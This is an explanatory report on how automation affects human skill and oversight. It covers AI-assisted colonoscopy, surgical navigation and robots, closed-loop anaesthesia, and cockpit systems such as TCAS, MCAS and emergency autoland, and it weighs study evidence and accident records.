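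This study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and the researchers did not randomly assign the doctors to the two kinds of training. One gifted or careless doctor in either group could account for much of the gap. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' gain with the software did not clearly last after it was removed, and some of them did very few examinations in the final phase. The colonoscopy evidence so far gives little support to the fear that trainees will never learn to find polyps. It is less informative about tasks in which the machine gives a finished answer, because a doctor using polyp software still has to steer the camera, look at the marked spot and decide what it is.

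None of these studies directly tested whether doctors had learned the software's mistakes. To do so, researchers would need to show doctors recorded examinations that the software had got wrong, without its markings, and compare those who had used the software with those who had not.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Van de Sande and colleagues compare the reallocation of doctors' skills to what happened with calculators and autopilots. Simulator studies of pilots make the autopilot comparison less reassuring than it sounds.

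In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation. In some runs they had no autopilot and no flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. A person acting as copilot carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

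The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. These skills had declined somewhat, especially in the busy missed approach, where the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in up to 38% of cases.

The pilots' thinking skills had lasted less well. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which works out the route and follows it. They also switched off the warnings for instrument failures and introduced three faults. One made every airspeed reading wrong, as happened before Air France 447 crashed. The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with tracking their position, deciding on the next step and recognising failures than with handling the controls.

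Their altitude errors illustrate the difference. When pilots flew the arrival by hand along a route the computer had worked out, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those errors averaged less than 1,000 feet. Without the computer, they missed 16%, and the five errors averaged 4,686 feet. One or two huge errors could account for that average, but imprecise hand-flying doesn't put a plane thousands of feet off. More likely, a pilot had lost his place in the procedure.

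An older experiment found the same pattern. Casner and colleagues report that in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. The pilots in the 747 study had kept flying, averaging 623 hours in the past year, but none of them ever practised beacon navigation without the computer.

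Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while using automation tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Actively following what the computer does may therefore preserve some skill, although weaker navigators may also let their minds wander more.

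The study tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, a Flight Safety Foundation article, reported that heavy use of automation "causes" pilots to lose proficiency, a stronger claim than the study's design supports. But the pilots had all trained in beacon navigation, and the 1971 experiment tested people before and after a break, so loss of skill is the most likely explanation. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors also cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills.

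### Surgeons, judges and police analysts

There is very little evidence about surgeons. Three of the 19 Polish doctors were general surgeons, and their adenoma detection rate fell from 21.8% (27 of 124 examinations) to 13.5% (10 of 74). The published confidence interval excludes zero, but recalculating it from these counts gives −18.9 to +2.4 points, so the paper has probably misprinted a sign and the fall could be due to chance. The surgeons were also looking for growths on a screen, so their results are weak evidence about whether a surgeon who relies on a navigation system forgets how to find her way through tissue without one.

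*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is an international survey of the risks that practitioners perceive in lung procedures, a neighbouring field, but perceived risk does not measure skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, whose search covered clinical AI, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

None of the colonoscopy or cockpit studies included judges or police analysts, so applying their results to either group is guesswork. A police force could fairly easily measure whether its analysts' skills decline. It could test them on old case files with known outcomes before buying analysis software, then again with fresh files each year after they start using it. A force that had not yet bought the software could serve as the comparison group.

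Courts would find this harder, because the outcome is missing for every defendant whom a judge detained. For the same reason, judges may have little predictive skill to lose. A risk score could still weaken other skills, such as questioning a defendant closely or noticing what is missing from a file. A study of judges would have to test those separately.

### Practice, recency rules and their costs

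The letters recommend "AI-off" practice, in which doctors work for scheduled periods with the software disabled. Bainbridge had suggested much the same for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals track each doctor's results with and without AI separately, because a good combined figure can hide a decline in either.

In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in almost half of their examinations, far more than a practice schedule would be likely to require, and their unaided detection still fell. If the software caused the decline, spending time without it is not enough to preserve the skill. Practice would probably need a target and prompt feedback, so that the doctor has a reason to search as she used to and finds out what she missed. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest cognitive forcing.

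Practising without the software can mean missing a patient's adenoma. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with software and 36.7% without it. Suppose a hospital turns the software off for one examination in 20. Out of every 10,000 patients, 500 would be examined without it, and doctors would miss adenomas in about 40 of them that they would have found with it. If practice prevented the whole six-point fall in detection seen in Poland, the software would have to be unavailable for about 670 other examinations to make up for those misses. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, says cyber-attacks and IT failures might make it unavailable, but few hospitals would expect outages on that scale.

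Doctors need to be able to spot growths themselves even while the software is running, because it doesn't mark all of them. This is a better reason for unaided practice on real patients than preparing for outages, which is a weak one.

Turning the software off may also harm patients much less than the trials imply. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference in detection with and without the software, and Pedersen and colleagues found none among experienced doctors. Budzyń and his co-authors make this point in their reply when they consider whether withholding AI harms patients. Where the software doesn't improve detection, hospitals can turn it off without harming patients, but they also have little reason to have it.

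Simulators and recorded examinations avoid the risk to patients, but they require staff time and equipment. A recording also tests only whether a doctor recognises a growth, not whether she can steer the camera to find it. For pilots, a simulator check has to include the skills that fade. An hour of smooth hand-flying would mostly test skills the 747 pilots had kept. Their simulator sessions took about five hours each, including lunch, and needed a second pilot and a simulated air traffic control room.

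Recency rules require people to have done a task within a set period. Under the rules that Casner and colleagues described in 2014, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but lost the right to fly on instruments, which demands more mental work, after only six months. These limits fit the pattern of forgetting in the 1971 experiment. They are easy to enforce because an inspector only has to read a logbook, but the logbook has to record practice of the specific skill being checked. Every pilot in the 747 study would have met a rule that counted flying hours, although none of them was practising navigation without the computer. A hospital that counted colonoscopies without recording how many were unaided would also fail to notice when doctors weren't practising unaided.

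Requiring people to perform well unaided before they can use the machine helps ensure that they learn the skill, but it also withholds help from those who may need it most. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the software, up from 31.9% before they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for it. A strict ban during training looks hard to justify for colonoscopy, since the doctors in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues learned well with the software on. A test without the software at the end of training would identify those who had come to depend on it.

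Whichever schedule a hospital chooses, patients in unaided sessions bear any extra risk, while most of the benefit goes to later patients. The Polish trial did not have to ask patients for consent, partly because the software was a routinely approved, minimally invasive device. Its researchers also considered it ethical to examine patients with or without AI, since both were routine care. That argument will weaken if AI becomes standard. A hospital could reduce the risk by having the doctor inspect each section of bowel unaided, then turn the software on for a second look before moving to the next. The examination would take longer, but the patient would still get the software's help and the doctor would find out at once what she had missed.

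## Operating rooms

A surgeon operating inside the skull who trusts a wrong display can injure an artery in a moment, whereas a doctor who misses a growth during a colonoscopy may still find it at the next examination. To keep the patient safe during surgery, somebody must notice the error and be able to stop it before it causes harm. How hard that is depends on whether a surgeon, a drug pump or a robot's cutting tool acts on the machine's output.

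### Navigation displays and the TruDi reports

Before image-guided navigation can show where an instrument is, the surgeon has to align the preoperative scan with the patient, a step called registration. In sinus surgery, she might touch several points on the face with a tracked pointer while the software calculates how to rotate and shift the scan so that the same points on it line up with those on the face. Cameras or a magnetic field then track the instrument relative to a marker on the patient's head, and the software shows the tip's position on the scan.

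If the registration is a few millimetres out, or the marker slips, later positions will be wrong, but the display will look as sharp as before. The surgeon can check the display by touching a landmark she can see through the endoscope, such as a ridge of bone, and seeing whether the instrument's tip appears there on the scan. She can also stop at any moment. But the endoscope doesn't show an artery behind a wall of bone. There the display may be her only guide, and she has no reason to stop if it is wrong.

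Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold its TruDi navigation system for about three years when it added machine learning in 2021. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that the US Food and Drug Administration had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

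The later reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

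Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records show he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which supplies blood to the brain. If so, he had the power to stop but did not know he needed to. Fernihough's suit claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that its president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool. Reuters could not verify these allegations. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the system, its AI and any injury.

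Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly rate. But the reports don't show how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail and that several may concern the same incident. As Integra points out, a report may show only that a surgeon was using the system when something went wrong. The two lawsuits add less evidence than two unrelated cases would, because the same surgeon performed both operations.

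None of this clears the software either. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many operations took place with and without the AI features. They would also need a record of what the display showed at the time of each injury, to compare with the actual location of the damage.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia

An anaesthetist working by hand reads the monitors, changes the rate of a pump and waits to see the effect. A closed-loop controller repeats that cycle automatically throughout the operation. Many controllers use the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from electrical activity in the brain. Lower values mean deeper unconsciousness. The controller compares the reading with a target and raises or lowers the dose of a drug that keeps the patient asleep, such as propofol. The anaesthetist is on the loop, because the controller keeps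 adjusting the pump unless she intervenes.

Automatic controllers are generally better than people at keeping the bispectral index (BIS) near its target. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients, in which automatic control increased the time within ten units of the BIS target by 17.6%. Patients under automatic control spent less time below 40, where anaesthesia is too deep, and no more time above 60, where it may be too light. The advantage does not appear in every group. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* cites a study of 40 children having heart surgery in which manual and automatic control gave similar results.

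*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese trial of a more ambitious controller, AsisTIVA, which gives three drugs at once. The trial randomly assigned 120 surgical patients to the controller or to an anaesthetist working by hand. For propofol, the software fits a curve to each patient's estimated drug concentrations and BIS readings, then calculates the concentration that should give a BIS of 45. It has no pain monitor to guide the painkiller, remifentanil, so it estimates the dose beyond which more would hardly reduce the need for propofol. For the muscle relaxant, rocuronium, it uses a device that stimulates a nerve four times and counts the responses, and it aims for one response.

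Sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87.2% of operating time with the controller and 65.2% with anaesthetists. Most of that gap came from muscle relaxation, which Nagata and colleagues consider less important than the other two. For sedation and pain relief together, the figures were 96.1% and 89.9%. Nearly all the patients were in fairly good health, and the trial excluded heart surgery. The measure of sedation also favoured the controller, because it depended partly on whether the BIS stayed between 35 and 55, and the controller aimed for the middle of that range.

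It is harder to show whether patients are better off. In the Japanese trial, patients in both groups took about the same time to wake up. Adverse events affected 90% of patients with the controller and all patients without it, and none was serious. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann found that closed-loop control shortened recovery after propofol by 1.3 minutes, but they rated the certainty of the evidence for most outcomes as low or very low.

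Trials of blood-pressure controllers have the same weakness. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six trials, with 215 patients, of controllers that adjusted norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. In the five trials that measured control, patients spent 34 percentage points more of their time in the target range (95% CI 20 to 47) and 18 points less with low pressure. Major adverse events did not differ significantly, but the trials were so small that the result is compatible with anything from an 85% reduction in risk to more than three times the risk. Follow-up in most of the trials also lasted only a few hours.

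In three of the six trials, the controllers were compared with intensive-care nurses. A nurse who also has to turn the patient and answer the telephone can't adjust a pump every few seconds. Much of the controllers' advantage may come from constant monitoring rather than better judgement, but that is still a good reason to use them.

### Returning control to the anaesthetist

A controller also needs a rule for when to stop controlling. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes entrance criteria as the information a device must have about the patient and its own state before automatic control begins, and exit criteria as the information it must give the user when automatic control is ending. If the device detects a fault and stops automatic control, it switches to a fallback mode, such as manual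 control or a dose that no longer responds to the sensor. The FDA recommends that the screen show the current mode and any change of mode, so that the anaesthetist doesn't assume the pump is still adjusting the dose automatically.

This handover depends on the device detecting the fault. Other drugs or an electric scalpel can disturb a brain monitor. If the monitor detects that the signal is poor, the controller can respond. If it passes on a plausible but wrong number, the controller will adjust towards the wrong dose, possibly without an alarm. The anaesthetist then has to notice from the patient's movements, blood pressure or heart rate that the number is wrong.

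When the brain signal is poor, AsisTIVA gradually raises the target concentration of propofol rather than simply handing back control. This reduces the risk of the patient waking while the reading is unreliable. But propofol can also lower blood pressure, so the anaesthetist may have to deal with an unreliable reading and low blood pressure at the same time. Nagata and colleagues say that she must watch the system continuously and respond quickly if a monitor or the infusion line fails. They also note that a surgeon can warn her of a painful step, whereas the controller can react only after the patient's body responds.

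Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a slow fault applies strongly to the control of blood pressure. Suppose a patient is bleeding where nobody can see it. Her pressure starts to fall, the controller gives more norepinephrine, and the pressure returns to target. An anaesthetist who looks only at the pressure would think she is stable. The rising dose is the sign of trouble, so the display needs to show the dose over time as prominently as the pressure.

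By the time an anaesthetist stops a pump, some of the drug is already in the patient's body, and stopping the pump doesn't reverse its effects. A limit on how much the pump can give may therefore protect the patient better than a stop button.

These systems are already entering routine use in Japan, where the national society of anaesthesiologists published criteria in 2023 for the hospitals and doctors that use them. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a report from December 2025, describes AsisTIVA as part of the anaesthesia in a trial of something else.

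### Six levels of surgical autonomy

Most surgical robots do not decide anything. The surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms reproduce her hand movements inside the patient. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a six-level scale to distinguish such machines from those that act by themselves. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of it to 49 robots the FDA had cleared by December 2023.

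| Level | What the machine does | Robots that Lee and colleagues counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Outside their scale |
| 1: robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42, including the da Vinci system |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a programmed action for one task | 4, including a waterjet that removes prostate tissue |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
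| 4: high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | None |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | None |

Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip operations, one takes prostate biopsies, and one removes hair follicles for transplant. The software for the bone-milling robot, TSolution One, plans a procedure for the patient's anatomy. The surgeon is in the loop when she reviews the plan and decides whether the robot should execute it. While the robot cuts, she is on the loop, watching the monitor and the cutting tool. She can stop it partway and usually has time to think, but she can't put back bone it has already removed. It is therefore best to catch an error in the plan before the cutting starts.

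*Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 article, puts bone milling at level 4 instead. It gives the same level to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the lasers cut a flap and reshape the tissue underneath. It also describes machines that deliver a preplanned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises. These are the most advanced uses in living patients that the article describes, and all follow a plan that a person has approved.

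*Surgery 4.0* and Lee and colleagues disagree over milling because *Surgery 4.0* emphasises that the machine acts on tissue without a human hand, while Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission separately assesses whether the machine generates options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result, rather than giving a single number. This is more useful for deciding what a surgeon must check. An eye laser executes almost everything but selects almost nothing, so the surgeon has to do most of the checking before it fires.

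Experiments outside the clinic have gone further. In 2025 engineers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot carry out part of a gallbladder removal by itself. After learning from videos of the task, it clipped and cut the duct and artery on a small number of gallbladders from dead pigs. Dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and bleeding and movement are two of the things most likely to disrupt a plan. The experiment also left out most of the operation, including the decision to operate. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, argues that no single measure is enough to evaluate such systems and that they need to be assessed for safety and clinical validity as well as technical performance.

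*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review of chest surgery, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. It describes level 3 robots as capable of suturing, but none of the three on Lee and colleagues' list sutures. Carrying out a fixed plan on bone is much easier than choosing each movement in soft tissue that shifts, tears and bleeds.

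### Regulation and liability

The FDA classifies medical devices by risk. It treats all 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review as moderate-risk, whether they copy a surgeon's movements or mill bone while she watches. It cleared 44 of them, as it does many new devices, because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The other five had no suitable predecessor and went through a separate risk assessment. Only 19 of the robots came with data from clinical testing, though these included all three at level 3.

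Software that advises can take the same route. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation quoted by Tuoi Tre News, says that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI. Small changes can thus add up to a very different machine, a problem that Lee and colleagues call predicate creep. There are signs that the checks are too light. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices under similar rules. The FDA unit that specialised in testing medical AI also lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025, though the government says its standards are as rigorous as before.

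In its guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA points out that a sensor may be accurate enough for a doctor to read but too inaccurate to drive a pump. A doctor can disregard a strange reading, whereas a controller acts on it unless it has been programmed not to. The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider automation bias, complacency and loss of skill among the people who supervise the device. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA may put robots at levels 4 and 5 in its high-risk class, which has the most stringent approval process. That would give patients better evidence, but the cost could keep smaller companies out.

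For now, much of the responsibility stays with the surgeon. The FDA says it prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. Lee and colleagues note that this definition makes the surgeon entirely responsible for the procedure's safety. The definition suits a console that reproduces her hand movements, but it poorly describes a robot that makes the cuts itself while she watches.

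A surgeon can be liable for negligence even if she followed the machine. A court would usually ask whether a reasonably careful surgeon would have done the same. If she could see the artery but went ahead because the display put it elsewhere, she made a commission error that will be hard to defend. If the artery was behind bone and she had checked the registration properly, the stronger claim may be that the product was defective. A negligence claim and a product defect claim can both succeed in the same case.

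Identifying the responsible company can also be difficult. Acclarent says in its court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it, and Fernihough has also sued several manufacturers. The surgeon in both cases had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, which makes it harder to treat the device's user and its seller as separate parties. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026, so the courts had not yet decided how to divide the blame.

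### Choosing the target and holding it

Keeping a BIS near 45, keeping blood pressure within a range and cutting bone to an approved shape are all control tasks. In each, someone has already set the target, a sensor shows within moments how far off the machine is, and constant small corrections matter more than insight. A machine may well do such work better than a person, and the trials suggest that for drug doses it often does.

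A robot can cut a knee very close to the planned shape, but that precision doesn't determine whether the patient should have a new knee. She has to weigh her pain against the risks and the weeks of recovery, and two people with identical scans can reasonably choose differently. Software can improve the estimates she relies on, but the operation still needs her consent.

Deciding when to stop can be just as personal. A surgeon removing a tumour may find that the last piece is stuck to a nerve. Removing it lowers the chance that the tumour will grow back, but may paralyse half of the patient's face. The patient is asleep, so the surgeon has to go by what she said beforehand about which outcome she feared more. A machine might estimate both risks better than the surgeon, but somebody would still have to tell it how bad paralysis would be for this patient compared with the tumour growing back,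 and that person should have talked to her.

Control tasks can involve such choices too. AsisTIVA never lets the target concentration of propofol fall below a set minimum, to keep patients from waking during surgery. In one patient in the Japanese trial, the BIS often fell below the intended range while the software was already at that minimum. Most people would probably accept anaesthesia that is somewhat too deep to avoid waking during surgery. But Eichhorn notes that excessively deep anaesthesia can lead to unstable circulation or to delirium afterwards, and a frail patient who has been delirious before may weigh these risks differently. The software lowers its minimum for patients aged 80 or over, but it cannot adjust it for an individual patient's fears.

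The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether a closed-loop device only holds a target or also sets it. An anaesthetist can safely leave much of the work of holding a target to a reliable controller. If the controller also sets the target, she needs to be able to see it, know why it was chosen, and change it before the patient is asleep.

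## Cockpits

An airliner's autopilot works much like an anaesthetic controller. It holds a height, heading and speed that a person has chosen, and the crew can disconnect it with a button under the thumb. Other cockpit systems have more authority. Some give instructions that pilots must obey, some limit what pilots can do with the controls, and a few fly the aircraft when the pilot can't.

### Collision advisories and Überlingen

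Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works without help from the ground. About once a second it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses successive replies to calculate how fast the gap is closing and how long remains until the aircraft are closest.

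When that time gets short, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the two keep converging, a resolution advisory follows, roughly half a minute or less before they would be closest. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit her vertical speed, and an instrument shows how steeply. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The software allows the pilot about five seconds to start responding. She normally disconnects the autopilot, flies the manoeuvre, informs the controller, and returns to her assigned height once TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

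On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two screens alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who could not see either TCAS instruction and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

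German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators had some warning in 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The main exception is when following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground.

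TCAS has more recent information than the controller, whose radar picture may be several seconds old. But the rule would make sense even if some pilots or controllers judged conflicts better than the software, because TCAS gives the two aircraft paired resolution advisories. The cargo crew's descent was safe only if the Russian aircraft climbed.

The pilot still has her hands on the controls and could refuse a TCAS instruction, but the rules give the machine the final decision. On some aircraft she no longer has to carry out the instruction herself. The autopilot flies the manoeuvre while she watches, which puts her on the loop. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a study of single-pilot operations, list automatic responses to TCAS among the functions already in use.

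### Envelope protection and MCAS

Every aircraft has limits on its speed, bank and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Above a certain angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. On Airbus jets since the A320 of the 1980s, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which normally keep the aircraft within those limits whatever she does. If she suddenly sees a hillside, she can pull the stick all the way back without stalling. Boeing's 777 and 787 make the controls heavier near a limit instead, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

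A hard limit suits a frightened pilot who has no time to judge how hard to pull. A soft limit lets the pilot override it in cases the designers did not foresee, such as when overstressing the aircraft is better than hitting something. It also helps if the computers have the wrong data. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight-control computers, which twice pitched the nose down in the cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had three sources for this reading, but the software that compared them failed to filter out one pattern of errors.

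Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that looked similar but worked quite differently. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on older 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal surface at the tail to push the nose down when the angle seemed too high.

| | Airbus envelope protection | MCAS as first built |
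|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack data | Three sensors, which the computers compare | One sensor, although the aircraft had two |
| Effect | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | Pushes the nose down, and does so again if the reading stays high |
| If sensors disagree | The computers reject the odd one out or withdraw the protection | No comparison, so MCAS keeps acting |
| What pilots knew | Part of their training | Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual |

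On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because the only sensor it was using gave a false high reading. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control column. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A false reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

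The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut electric power to the tail surface. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly, and federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. A crew in a real failure also faced several other warnings caused by the same faulty sensor, and the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed.

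The Ethiopian crew used the switches to cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override helps only if pilots use it while it still works, and Boeing had estimated how long they would have from the reactions of an ideal pilot.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they turned off the power to the tail surface and landed safely. This shows that a crew could handle the fault, but not that Boeing was right to depend on it. In the redesigned system, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

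### Air France 447

Withdrawing a protection when the sensors disagree prevents the computers from acting on bad data, but the pilots must then fly without it. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

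The aircraft was flying normally until then, and would probably have continued to if the crew had held the nose at its usual angle and left the engines at cruise power. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the stick back, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the pilots never recognised the stall, even though a warning sounded for much of the time. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

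The crew had authority over the controls and a few minutes to use it, but they lacked information. The autopilot had disconnected without making clear which readings were false. Later the aircraft was flying so slowly that the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the data became valid again and the warning came back, so anyone relying on the alarm would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

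The pilots also lacked recent practice at flying by hand at that height. A simulator study of airline crews found that working out what has failed is a harder skill to keep than flying by hand. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of takeover from automation in 1983.

Better training can help, and so can a more gradual handover of control to the crew. The standard procedure for unreliable airspeed is to set a known nose angle and engine power, neither of which depends on the airspeed reading. A computer could hold those settings while the crew looked for the fault.

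### When the pilot cannot act

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a tight turn can't hand over control, so American F-16s and F-35s carry an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and continually calculates the last moment when a hard recovery would still clear the ground. If the pilot has done nothing by then, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

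The engineers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot, and their third that it prevent a collision. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would turn off a system that kept pulling them away from it. Because the system waits until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, it rarely overrides a correct decision. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since it entered service in 2014. In one case, a student passed out over Arizona and his F-16 went into a dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

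Some small passenger aircraft have an emergency autoland system. Rutten and colleagues explain that a passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when it determines that the pilot is unable to fly. They found it unclear how the system determines this. Once started, it chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway.

Its first known use in a real emergency came in December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air in Colorado. The aircraft lost cabin pressure and the system started automatically. The designers had built it for people who couldn't fly, but according to the operator, the two pilots were wearing oxygen masks, fully conscious and able to take over, and they chose to let the system land the aircraft. Their choice was reasonable in the circumstances, but pilots who make it often will have less practice at the landings they may one day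 have to do themselves.

### One pilot awake in the cruise

If a machine can land an aircraft, an airline may question the need for two pilots in the cockpit throughout a long flight. European rules require two on commercial flights by jets and by any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the results of a study it had commissioned on whether either of two ways to relax this rule could be as safe as flying with two pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is on board.

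*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed eMCO using earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In the version tested, one pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes. Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies alone, but the longer absence raises four main hazards.

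*Incapacitation.* A pilot may collapse or just become confused or drowsy. In a 1971 experiment, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a subtle incapacitation, and a minute and a half on average. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a fellow pilot for every kind of impairment. Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, but they may not work if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. Software can look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time during cruise.

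A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes away on average, five times as long as a colleague needed in the experiment. The attendant might also miss signs that another pilot would catch. Cargo flights have no attendants.

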